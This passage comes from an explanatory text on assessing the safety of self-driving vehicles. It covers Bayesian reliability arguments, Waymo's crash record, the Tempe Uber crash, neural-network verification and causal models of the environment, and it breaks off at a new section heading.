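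Real assessors have to consider every possible rate, not just two, and few can justify a probability for each. They often choose a standard curve, called a prior, because it is plausible or easy to calculate with. The choice hardly matters if the test produces many failures, but it can decide the result if there are none. Two common priors, the uniform and the Jeffreys, are both supposed to express little or no opinion about the rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, an assessor using the uniform prior needs 275 million miles without a death, the same as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. An assessor using the Jeffreys prior needs 176 million.

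### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference is a statistical method that combines limited prior knowledge with operating data and reports the least favourable conclusion consistent with both. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method finds the one that leads to the lowest confidence. Zhao and colleagues work through a case with self-driving cars:

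1. The assessor sets the limit at the human rate, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.
2. The assessor is 90 per cent confident, before any driving on public roads, that the car meets a goal a hundred times stricter, and has no other opinion about the rate except that it can't be below one death in 10¹⁵ miles.
3. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90 per cent exactly at the goal, the worst rate that still meets it. It puts the other 10 per cent just above the human rate. A much more dangerous car would probably have killed someone during the test, whereas a car just over the limit has the best chance of getting through unnoticed.
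4. The assessor updates this prior with n miles of driving without a death.

If g is the goal and h the human rate, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is then

0.9 × e^(−gn) / (0.9 × e^(−gn) + 0.1 × e^(−hn))

The odds that the car meets the goal, rather than having the human death rate, start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence. That takes 69 million miles without a death. A car at the human rate has a 47 per cent chance of driving that far without a death, and a car at the goal has a 99 per cent chance, so doing so raises the odds by a factor of 2.1.

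| Confidence in the goal before road testing | Miles without a death needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10 and 90 per cent, and the others follow from the same formula. The last row shows how much the result depends on the prior, since an assessor who is already 95 per cent sure needs no further evidence.

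The assessor therefore needs good grounds for the 90 per cent. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. They would base the figure on how similar systems turned out after long use, but little such data exists. The group called the problem of justifying strong enough priors unsolved in 2019 and still listed it as a subject for research in 2020.

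The savings are also limited. If the shuttle team were 90 per cent confident that the failure rate was a hundred times below the SIL 3 limit, it would need 7.5 million failure-free hours instead of 30 million, which would take fifty shuttles 38 years instead of 150. The method is more practical for modest targets. An assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence in a rate of one failure in 10,000 miles needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles to support a limit of one in 1,000. No amount of safe driving can support a claim stricter than the original goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about how far below the goal the rate might be.

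By the same method, a single death would raise the total that the assessor needs from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The death changes the least favourable prior to one in which a car that meets its goal is almost perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles, so a death is very strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal. If the assessor had set the lowest possible rate at one death in 10¹² miles, the total would be about 920 million miles. Hardly anyone could say which of these two minimums is right, yet the choice changes the total by more than 600 million miles.

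### Letting a fleet grow in steps

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, aim to estimate only the chance of a self-driving car accident in the next few months. This is mainly what a company needs to know when it is about to put a few cars on the road. They accept that nobody can give a meaningful figure for long-run safety before the cars are in extensive use. But if the first few months pass safely, the company has grounds to run more cars for the next period. They call this process "confidence bootstrapping".

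Suppose the shuttle team is 90 per cent confident that its braking function is perfect in Rushby's sense, but has no idea how often it would fail otherwise. After t safe hours, the chance of another s safe hours is

(0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−q(t+s))) / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−qt))

where q is the failure rate of an imperfect function. The cautious team uses whichever q makes this chance smallest. A very high q would already have caused a failure, and a very low one is unlikely to cause a failure soon, so the worst value lies in between. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution to problems of this kind. Here the answer depends only on how long the next period is compared with the past:

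| Next period, compared with all safe operation so far | Chance of a failure, at worst |
|---|---|
| A tenth as long | 0.4% |
| Equally long | 2.6% |
| Five times as long | 6.0% |
| Ten times as long | 7.3% |

With no prior evidence, Littlewood and Strigini could claim only a 50 per cent chance that the next period would be as safe as an equally long past one. The shuttle team can claim at least 97.4 per cent. The team could run the shuttles for 1,000 hours, then another 1,000, then 2,000, and so on, adding shuttles so that each step takes a reasonable time. Fifteen doublings would bring the total past 30 million hours. The chance of a failure across all the steps is at most 10 per cent, because the team is 90 per cent confident that there will never be one.

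The approach is weakest at the start, when there is no past operation. The table doesn't apply then, and the worst case is a 10 per cent chance of a failure in the first period. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has long worked on the safety of self-driving cars, objects in *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) that a company exposes other road users to undue risk when it relies on early miles to show that further miles are safe. He argues that the argument from "probably perfect" software has the same problem. In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he says more bluntly that testing for safety with no driver in the car is itself unsafe, and that bootstrapping won't fix that.

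Koopman also applies the objection to updates. Companies often release new software to a few vehicles before the rest, but people near those first vehicles bear the same kind of unproven risk. In the shuttle calculation, t goes back to zero after an update unless the team can justify carrying over evidence from the old version (see the section on keeping assurance valid).

Bishop and colleagues have a partial answer. Some system has to be the first of its kind in use, and their method keeps exposure small while there is little evidence. A company can also begin with a driver aboard, but those miles are evidence about the safety of the car and driver together, and the Arizona crash showed how unreliable such a driver can be. Their method still can't make the first period of use safe. If the 90 per cent is too optimistic, pedestrians who never agreed to take part may be hurt.

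Koopman would apply bootstrapping to the safety case instead of to vehicle testing. The two positions are closer than they seem, because the 90 per cent confidence that there is no deadly fault must also come from an argument about the design. They differ on how strong that argument must be before the vehicles run without a driver. Koopman's position is stronger, since a 10 per cent chance of a deadly fault is far too high for a street with pedestrians, however carefully the fleet grows afterwards.

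### Cautious methods with optimistic results

Assessors can easily become overconfident even when they use the least favourable prior, for example by using the prior that was worst for one claim to support another. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for the average failure rate isn't the worst for the probability of meeting a limit. Swapping the two gives a result that is too optimistic, except where they coincide. Salako and Muhammad likewise stress that an analysis is conservative only for a particular claim, statistical model and set of observations.

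The miles a fleet drives are also not all independent tests. A fleet that drives all summer in good weather may go a long time without trouble and then have several failures in the first week of snow. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor assign some probability to failures and successes coming in runs. Safe driving then raises confidence at first, but can eventually lower it. A good car would be expected to produce a very long run of successes, but so would a bad car whose successes come in very long runs. If the assessor's goal allows even a small failure rate, the second explanation slowly becomes more probable. In some cases, a few isolated failures would leave the assessor more confident than none at all, because they show that the conditions do vary.

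The most recent warning is about records that leave out what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks a system's behaviour during operation and triggers a safe response when it crosses a limit. Each time the driving software proposes a movement, the monitor either allows it or intervenes. A false positive is an intervention when there is no danger, such as braking the shuttle hard on an empty street, and a false negative is a failure to intervene when the movement is dangerous, such as not braking for a pedestrian.

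Distinguishing between kinds of monitor error takes more work than recording each one as "one monitor error". If the monitor lets the shuttle continue, the team can see what happens next, but if it brakes, the team has to use a simulator to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise.

Salako and Muhammad compare an assessor who knows only the total number of errors with one who knows how many there were of each type. Both are 90 per cent confident at the start that the monitor makes at most about one error in nine billion decisions. As long as there are no errors, both need the same number of decisions to reach 95 per cent confidence in a given limit. Then the monitor makes one error, and both want to know how many correct decisions would restore their confidence:

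- The assessor who knows only the total needs a finite number.
- The assessor who knows that it was a false positive may never recover. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, a good monitor might make only false negatives. On that assumption, the false positive proves that this monitor isn't a good one, and no amount of later success can change that.
- If the assessor can argue that even the best monitor makes some errors of each type, at least one in 10¹⁵ decisions, recovery is possible. After an initial run of about 9 × 10¹¹ decisions, it takes about 10¹³ more, roughly a thousand times as many as with the coarse record.

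So the assessor with less information ends up more confident, although both assessors used the least favourable prior. The guarantee covers only the evidence used in the calculation, and the coarse record left out the most damaging detail. Salako and Muhammad propose that the assessor repeat the calculation for every possible mix of errors and use the lowest result. With two errors of unknown type, there are three mixes to check.

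These are mathematical results with illustrative figures, and Salako and Muhammad don't translate them into accidents per mile. The thousandfold difference also appears only after an enormous number of decisions. If the assessor can rule out an error-free type, the coarse and detailed records give similar answers until roughly 10¹¹ decisions. A monitor that makes ten decisions a second reaches that number in about 3 million hours, which would take fifty shuttles fourteen years but several thousand robotaxis only months. The case in which confidence never recovers doesn't require so many decisions, but it depends on a suspicion so extreme that few engineers would share it. Despite these limits, companies should record the type of each error while they still have the data to determine it.

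### Learning from near misses

Serious crashes are rare, so researchers sometimes count more frequent events instead. Test drivers of self-driving cars record "disengagements", in which the driver takes over or the car hands back control. Zhao and colleagues analysed 528 of these from 51 months of Waymo's tests. After comparing eight reliability growth models and correcting their biases, they estimated that Waymo's cars would typically drive 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement.

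They recommend such forecasts for planning tests but not for judging safety. Drivers take over when nothing is wrong, for example because the ride is uncomfortable, and miss dangers that happen to end well. As the car improves, they may also pay less attention and intervene too late. A company under pressure to report fewer disengagements can do so by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. A trend over past versions can't be used to tell whether the latest update made the car worse.

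Extreme value theory uses the severity of near misses as well as their number. Hydrologists use it to estimate how often a river will rise higher than it ever has on record, and traffic researchers apply it to crashes. For each encounter with a pedestrian, the shuttle team would record the shortest time to collision, meaning how long it would take to hit the pedestrian if neither changed speed or direction. In a crash, this time reaches zero. The team keeps only the encounters below a threshold, say 1.5 seconds, and notes how far below it each one went. If the threshold is extreme enough, these excesses usually follow a known curve, the generalised Pareto distribution:

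P(excess greater than y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ determines how large the excesses typically are, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the large ones become rare. The team estimates both from the near misses and then extends the curve to an excess of 1.5 seconds, which is a crash. With a scale of 0.4 seconds, the result depends heavily on the shape:

| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss is a crash |
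|---|---|
| −0.3 | zero |
| −0.2 | 1 in 1,024 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 110 |
| 0 (the limiting case) | 1 in 43 |

If the true shape is −0.2, an estimate from 100 near misses has a 95 per cent margin of about ±0.16, a range that includes the shapes in the first three rows. The estimated scale changes along with the shape and partly offsets this, but the team would still need many more near misses to give a useful figure.

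The method also assumes that crashes are worse versions of near misses. This is reasonable for the running child, because the shuttle brakes late for her every time, sometimes slightly and sometimes too late to stop. It is much less reasonable for a pedestrian whom the shuttle doesn't detect against a low sun. There may be few milder versions of that failure to learn from, and if the team relies on the shuttle's own sensors, the near misses may not appear in the log either. The traffic, weather and software must also stay much the same, or the curve will describe a mix of conditions that no longer exists. Extreme value theory can therefore give an early estimate of the rate of familiar kinds of crash, which the team can later check against real crash counts, but it can't account for a kind of failure that doesn't appear in the data.

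### The largest driverless fleet

Waymo has the longest record of driving cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles driven this way by the end of March 2026. About 81 million were in Phoenix, 67 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 52 million in Los Angeles, 16 million in Austin and 5 million in Atlanta.

Waymo compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The percentages below are Waymo's. Its data page also gives the difference in serious crashes, and *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the other two. Dividing these figures gives the last two columns.

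| Crashes with | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected for humans | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 94% | 47 | about 50 | about 3 |
| An airbag deployed | 82% | 306 | about 373 | about 67 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 707 | about 862 | about 155 |

Chance can't explain differences this large. Even for the class with only three crashes, the 95 per cent range for the reduction is about 82 to 99 per cent, if the human figure is right. The results have also been stable. In its previous update, after 170 million miles, Waymo reported reductions of 92, 83 and 82 per cent. An earlier edition of the data showed reductions of 93 per cent in crashes that injured pedestrians, 86 per cent for cyclists and 82 per cent for motorcyclists.

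All these figures come from Waymo, the company that runs the cars. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections than with human drivers. Reviewers have checked the study's method, but Waymo's own researchers wrote it, so it isn't an independent measurement. Outsiders can check part of the data, because companies have to report crashes of automated vehicles to the federal road safety agency. But the mileage comes from Waymo, and the comparison depends just as much on the estimate for human drivers.

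That estimate is hard to make because human drivers don't report every scrape, whereas Waymo's cars record very minor contacts. In 45 per cent of the crashes Waymo reported, the impact changed the car's speed by less than one mile an hour, and Waymo says it can't yet compare these reliably with human crashes. It therefore makes sense to concentrate on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. Injury counts are also biased, because a driverless car has no driver to injure and sometimes no passengers. Airbag counts are less affected by this, and they show a reduction of the same size.

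Critics also question the comparison with an average driver. Strigini (2021) points out that the average includes drunk drivers, and that some people therefore want self-driving cars to be ten or a hundred times safer. But he also cites an estimate by Kalra and Groves that soon introducing cars that prevent 10 per cent of deaths would save more lives over thirty years than waiting for cars that prevent 90 per cent.

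A good average can also conceal particular dangers. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that the industry has to deal with "risk hot-spots" as well as net risk. For example, a fleet could have far fewer crashes than human drivers overall but still be more dangerous near school buses. Among other tests, Koopman and Widen would also require that the computer not drive in a way that would count as negligent in a person, and that the risk be acceptable at a fine-grained level as well as in total. Waymo's figures are still impressive, but they can't be the only test.

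### What the record can show about deaths

Waymo's main crash category combines deaths with serious injuries, and deaths alone are still too rare for a comparison with human drivers. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths in 220 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 9 per cent chance of causing no deaths over that distance, and a 31 per cent chance of causing at most one. Kalra and Paddock's rate is national, so it is only a rough guide to city streets.

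Under conservative Bayesian inference, two reasonable people's confidence could still differ widely. Suppose nobody had died in any of these crashes. The assessor who started 90 per cent confident in the strict goal would be 99 per cent confident that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, while the one who started at 10 per cent would be only 55 per cent confident.

A single death would reduce the optimist's guaranteed confidence from 99 per cent to about 0.001 per cent. No sensible person would change their mind that much, and the result is partly due to how the case is set up. A goal of one death in about nine billion miles may make sense for deaths that the car causes, but it makes little sense for a record that includes every crash regardless of fault, because even a perfect car will sometimes be hit by a speeding driver. An assessor applying this method to Waymo's record would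 have to separate the deaths the car caused from the others or choose much less extreme figures.

The fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in July 2026 and would reach the sceptic's 476 million in mid-2027. Driving the 5 billion miles needed to detect a 20 per cent improvement would still take more than twenty years. But if Waymo reduces deaths by as much as it reduces airbag crashes, the difference will be detectable much sooner. Human drivers would cause about 6.5 deaths in 600 million miles, and a fleet 80 per cent safer would cause about one. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 1 per cent chance of causing one death or none. Waymo should reach 600 million miles in early 2028, though by then much of the record will come from software it no longer uses.

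## Open environments and learned components

The shuttle's detection software must report any pedestrian within 15 metres in at most 0.3 seconds. Testers can measure the distance and the time, but "pedestrian" is harder to define. The word surely covers people in wheelchairs or on crutches, and it should cover a child whose feet are all that can be seen beneath a parked van. It should not cover a woman pictured on a bus-stop poster, but it does cover a real woman standing in front of the poster. The team can add a clause for each of these cases, but the shuttle will still encounter people who fit none of the clauses.

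Engineers can state what the brake controller should do for every range of its inputs, because those inputs are a handful of numbers. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. With 256 possible values for each, there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ such pictures, and nobody can write down which of them show a pedestrian. People recognise pedestrians without being able to state the rule they use, which is the main reason engineers train a network instead of programming the rule. The training examples stand in for the missing part of the specification, so there is a gap from the start between what the team intended and what it wrote.

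### Making the world smaller

One way to narrow the gap is to restrict where the system works. The operational design domain is the stated conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and airspace, in which an autonomous system is meant to work. For the shuttle, it might be one street, in daylight, at up to 25 km/h, with no snow and at most light rain.

Such restrictions matter a great deal for learned components. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes test results for a network that classifies traffic signs. The network correctly classified 96 per cent of German signs, but only 88 per cent of Belgian and 82 per cent of Chinese ones, even though the comparison left out signs that Germany doesn't have. A team that trained the network on German signs could reasonably claim only Germany as the network's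 domain.

But the domain limits conditions much better than it limits behaviour, so the shuttle team can rule out snow but not children who run. The shuttle also has to detect when it has left its domain, so "light rain" needs a measurable definition and a sensor, and the sensor can be wrong too.

ISO 21448, which became a full standard for road vehicles in 2022, deals with the hazards that remain. It complements ISO 26262, which covers faults, and its subject is the functional insufficiency, a shortcoming in the specification or performance of a system that can cause harm although no part has failed. A triggering condition is something in the situation that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. For the shuttle, the analysis might begin like this:

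| Triggering condition | Functional insufficiency | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun on a wet road | The network misses people who stand out poorly against the glare (performance) | No braking |
| A child runs towards the road | The requirement covers only people already in the shuttle's path (specification) | Late braking |
| Steam rises from a drain | The network reports a pedestrian (performance) | Hard braking for no reason |

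ISO 21448 also distinguishes known scenarios from unknown ones. The team can test each known hazardous scenario and improve the design, but it has to search for the unknown ones and estimate roughly how many remain.

A statistical rule due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a rough estimate of how often the shuttle will meet something new. Suppose the team logs 10,000 encounters with pedestrians and sorts them into kinds, and 40 of the kinds occur exactly once. The chance that the next encounter is of a kind not in the log is then about 40 in 10,000, or 0.4 per cent. The SIL 3 limit calculated earlier was one dangerous failure in a million encounters. To meet it, even a shuttle that was perfect in every familiar situation could mishandle no more than one in 4,000 of the unfamiliar ones. The estimate depends on how finely the team sorts its log and on the street staying the same, so it indicates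 only the rough scale of the problem.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a converted Volvo, had been travelling at 45 mph. As mentioned earlier, the operator was looking at her phone, but the software had detected Herzberg in plenty of time.

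According to the NTSB, the system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then roughly 100 metres away, and at that speed it could have stopped in about 40 metres with firm braking. The system classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It kept tracking her but could not correctly predict her path because the classification changed several times, according to an NTSB passage quoted by Streetsblog USA (2019). Classification affects the prediction because a car will probably stay in its lane, unlike a person pushing a bicycle across the road.

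WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes investigators as saying that the design also "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the system determined that a collision was imminent. It could no longer avoid Herzberg by braking within its limits, and Uber had designed it to rely on the operator rather than brake in an emergency just to make a crash less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. By a rough calculation, hard braking after a half-second delay would have reduced the impact speed to below 30 mph.

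Investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance. Under ISO 21448, the system's changing classification of the pedestrian was an insufficiency of performance. Its failure to account for jaywalkers and its rule against braking to soften a crash were insufficiencies of specification. The Volvo's own pedestrian-avoidance system might have offered some protection, but it was off by design whenever Uber's system was being tested.

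The triggering condition was also ordinary. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away, and brickwork on the median looked like a path across it, although signs prohibited crossing there. A few months later, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on that stretch in one day. A nearby musical event probably raised the numbers, but anyone who had watched the route for a few days would have seen people on foot where the design did not account for them.

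Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). That may well be true, but the engineers already knew which case they had to fix. Fortune also reported that the unit testing the cars had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and weak safety culture among the contributing causes. It also named Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the fact that Herzberg was impaired and crossing outside a crosswalk. Given these findings, the crash is poor evidence that a careful developer would miss jaywalkers, but it is still good evidence that a system can detect a person, follow her for more than five seconds and have no adequate response.

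### The usual checks on a neural network

Suppose the shuttle team is more careful than Uber and wants to assess its network fully under conventional rules. Reviewers would begin with traceability. Aviation developers have to trace software behaviour to documented requirements. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* contrasts this with a network, which developers train to find statistical relationships in data.

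A reviewer can trace the brake controller's requirement "restart if no data arrives for a tenth of a second" to a few lines of code. She can trace the network's requirement "detect people in wheelchairs" only as far as the training data, perhaps 600 pictures of people in wheelchairs. She can't trace it further, to the parts of the network that respond to wheelchairs, because training has spread what the network learned from those pictures across millions of numbers, which also encode everything else it learned. She also can't trace any one of those numbers back to the requirement it serves, so she can't find the functions nobody asked for.

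Code coverage exposed missing tests in the braking decision, but it reveals almost nothing about how well a neural network has been tested. The code that runs a network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions. A single picture of an empty street exercises nearly all of it, so full coverage would show only that the arithmetic works.

Repairs to a neural network are also harder to review than repairs to conventional code. A reviewer can examine a programmer's correction to one branch of a program. Retraining a network with 500 added pictures of people on crutches may change almost all of its weights, and the network may get worse at recognising other people.

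Conventional testing also depends on similar inputs giving similar results. A tester who finds that a brake controller works at 20 and 21 km/h normally assumes that it works at 20.5. With a neural network, a change to the input too small for a person to notice can switch the output from "pedestrian" to "road". *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes these fragile boundaries between outputs as a well-known weakness of machine learning, and adds that common detectors come with no specification of their errors.

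### Proving that small changes do no harm

Researchers have made the most progress on this last problem. A network f is locally robust at a picture x₀ with the correct answer c if

f(x) = c for every picture x in which no value differs from x₀ by more than ε

If brightness values run from 0 to 255 and ε is one step, each value may go up by one, go down by one or stay the same. The small picture above then has about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ variants, far too many to test, so verifiers calculate limits that hold for all of them at once.

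A tiny network is enough to show how. Let a be the change in brightness of some part of the picture, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Two neurons compute max(0, a) and max(0, −a), and the network answers "pedestrian" if this score is positive:

score = 1.5 − max(0, a) − max(0, −a)

1. The verifier works out the range of each neuron. Both lie between 0 and 1.
2. It combines the worst values. The score is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which proves nothing, because the bound allows a wrong answer.
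3. It splits the problem. If a is positive or zero, the second neuron gives 0 and the score is at least 0.5. If a is negative, the first neuron gives 0 and the score is again at least 0.5.
4. Both cases are safe, so the answer is "pedestrian" for every permitted a.

The first bound was too pessimistic because it allowed both neurons to reach their maximum together, which can't happen. Splitting removes such impossible combinations, but each split can double the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons of this type could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. The best tools use most of their computation to calculate tight bounds, so that they rarely have to split.

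Kaulen and colleagues report the results of the 2025 competition, which ran seven tools on rented computers of equal cost. The winner was α,β-CROWN, built by a team led from the University of Illinois. It solved 2,575 cases in the main track, giving proofs for 1,493 and counterexamples for 1,082. The table gives its results on some of the tasks. Parameters are the values learned during training.

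| Task | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Small pictures, transformer networks | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Small pictures, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
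| Slightly larger pictures, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Photographs | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

These counts don't show how well a tool would do on ordinary pictures, because for several tasks the proposers had removed the cases that a simple method could prove. For the transformers, they had also removed cases with easily found counterexamples. The time limits were short, about two minutes per case for the first and third tasks. The photograph result is less surprising than the network's size suggests, because the permitted changes ranged from a single pixel to the whole picture. Still, a proof about a network with 138 million parameters would have seemed out of reach a few years ago. VNN-COMP (2026) scheduled the next round for July 2026 in Lisbon.

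The proofs are not fully reliable. In one task, the proposers had hidden a counterexample in each of 50 cases, but two tools declared 12 and 18 of them safe. Some counterexamples broke the property on one computer but not on another because different hardware rounds numbers differently. This is the second danger on Rushby's list in the section on strict development, that a proof may not apply to the program as it actually runs.

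A correct proof also covers much less than the shuttle team needs. Each case is normally one picture and one ε, so a thousand proofs cover only slight changes to a thousand pictures, and the shuttle will never see exactly those pictures again. The proof doesn't establish that the original answer was right either, since a network can overlook a child in the original picture and in every slightly changed version of it. The changes that matter on a street are mostly large. When the sun comes out, thousands of pixels change by far more than one step. One of the competition's tasks used camera movements instead of arbitrary changes to pixels, but the movements were about a hundredth of a millimetre.

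The networks in the first row of the table are an exception because they have only five inputs, which describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. Engineers can therefore write requirements for whole regions of the sky, and a tool can already verify the network against them. They cannot do the same for pedestrians, and the missing specification is at least as great an obstacle as the size of the network.

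One line of research makes it possible to prove statements about positions instead of pixels. In one competition task, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The designers added a second network that generates these images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing the surroundings, and feeds them to the first. Verification tools could then analyse the two networks together, and α,β-CROWN settled all 60 cases. But such a proof covers only images the second network can generate, so the designers have to show that this network leaves out nothing important.

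*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* addresses how to correct a vehicle's perception so that the vehicle stays safe, given a controller that keeps it safe when perception is perfect. The shuttle needs 9.5 metres to stop. If the team knew that the network never overestimates a distance by more than 2 metres, the shuttle could brake whenever the reported distance is 11.5 metres or less. The team could then replace "see correctly" with a written limit on overestimation. This does not help when the network misses a pedestrian altogether, because there is no distance to correct.

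### How good is 99.5 per cent?

Most evidence about a learned component still comes from testing it on human-labelled images. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) analyses the causes of uncertainty in safety arguments for autonomous AI-based systems. A hypothetical example shows how much such uncertainty can matter. Suppose the shuttle's network must succeed in at least 99 per cent of cases, and it passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, a measured success rate of 99.5 per cent.

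Chance alone makes little difference with so many tests. The standard error is

√(0.995 × 0.005 / 40,000) ≈ 0.00035

so the 95 per cent range is about 99.43 to 99.57 per cent. But this calculation takes for granted that every label is right and that the tests are a fair sample of use. Suppose that, to allow for doubts about both, the team discounts 296 of the passes, or about one in 134. The estimate then falls to 98.76 per cent, and the network misses its target.

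This seemingly small adjustment raises the failure rate from 0.5 to 1.24 per cent, an increase of about two and a half times. Reasons for this much doubt are easy to imagine. If the person who labelled a picture overlooked a pedestrian in a dark coat and the network did too, the test counts as a pass. If the team photographed the street mostly in summer, few of the 40,000 tests will include low sun.

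A hundred times as many tests of the same kind would shrink the statistical margin tenfold but leave the adjustment of 0.74 percentage points unchanged. The team has to examine the labels and the sample directly, for example by asking a second group to relabel 1,000 of the pictures. If that group found four errors, the true rate of labelling errors could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1 per cent, a range wider than the measured failure rate. The standard error can therefore leave out more uncertainty than it includes.

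The target for a single picture also has to be linked to the safety of the whole system. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) addresses this link for a network that detects a type of sign in time for an aircraft to stop. The system looks at 12 successive results and confirms the sign if enough of them are positive. Suppose it needs nine (the threshold is invented here). It then misses the sign only if the network fails on at least four pictures. If the failures are independent, a network with a success rate of 99.5 per cent misses about one sign in 3.3 million. Lowering the success rate slightly, to 98.76 per cent, raises this to about one in 93,000, which is 36 times as many.

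Successive pictures of the same sign, however, are far from independent. If glare hides the sign from the camera throughout one approach in a thousand, the system misses at least one sign in a thousand, however well it does on the average picture. The multiplication for the two brake circuits also left out a shared cause of failure.

A team might at least revise its confidence as conditions change. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) does this for a network that detects traffic cones so that a car can recognise roadworks on a motorway. Subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one, so it can distinguish a network that has hardly been tested from one that fails half the time. Test results from the design stage provide the starting opinion, and results during driving update it. The trial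 took place in a simulator, where the true position of every cone is known. On a real motorway, the true positions would not be available during the drive, so the team would need a substitute, such as whether the camera and the laser scanner agree.

### Causal models of the environment

A team can replace a general doubt about sampling with a calculation only if it knows which conditions make the network fail and how often they occur. A causal model of the environment is one way to record that knowledge. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) uses causes and effects to organise and combine the evidence in a safety argument. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) offers a formal version. Its models represent the environmental and internal conditions under which the system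 can operate safely, in a form that people can read and a computer can check.

For the shuttle, part of such a model might look like this:

- Time of day and season determine the height of the sun.
- Recent rain determines whether the road is wet.
- A low sun and a wet road together cause glare.
- Glare and dark clothing lower the contrast between a pedestrian and the background.
- Low contrast makes the network more likely to miss the pedestrian.

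The team adds a probability or a formula to each step. Suppose the network misses one in ten pedestrians in glare and one in 1,000 otherwise. If one test picture in 1,000 contains glare, the miss rate in testing is 0.11 per cent (0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.001). On wet November afternoons, when perhaps one encounter in 20 happens in glare, the network misses 0.6 per cent (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001). The team can calculate this before November and decide to suspend the service whenever the road is wet and the sun is low.

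A causal model can also help the team choose the right remedy. Suppose most of the misses occur around half past four in winter, when the sun is low and people leaving a hospital shift cross in groups, hiding one another. A shade over the camera would reduce the misses caused by the sun but not those caused by crowding. If the two conditions always occur together, the team can't separate their effects using the log alone. With a causal model, the team can identify a test that would separate them, such as driving the route at the same hour on overcast days.

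The model itself is unproven. Someone has to choose which conditions to include, and if they omit steam from drains, its predictions will be precise but won't account for steam. Hazard analysis has the same completeness problem, and drawing arrows between the conditions doesn't solve it. Zou and colleagues illustrate their method but don't show that its predictions come true on a road. In an article for the University of York, Zou asks how anyone can know whether a model of the world is adequate for safety assurance. A team could reasonably test its model by publishing predicted miss rates for the coming winter and comparing them with the results in spring. Even a good result would cover only common conditions, so Butler and Finelli's warning about models applies here too.

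A causal model still seems worth having. To build one, the team has to write down assumptions that would otherwise go unexamined when they choose test pictures, and a reviewer who knows the street can point out what is missing.

### New guidance for cars and other autonomous systems

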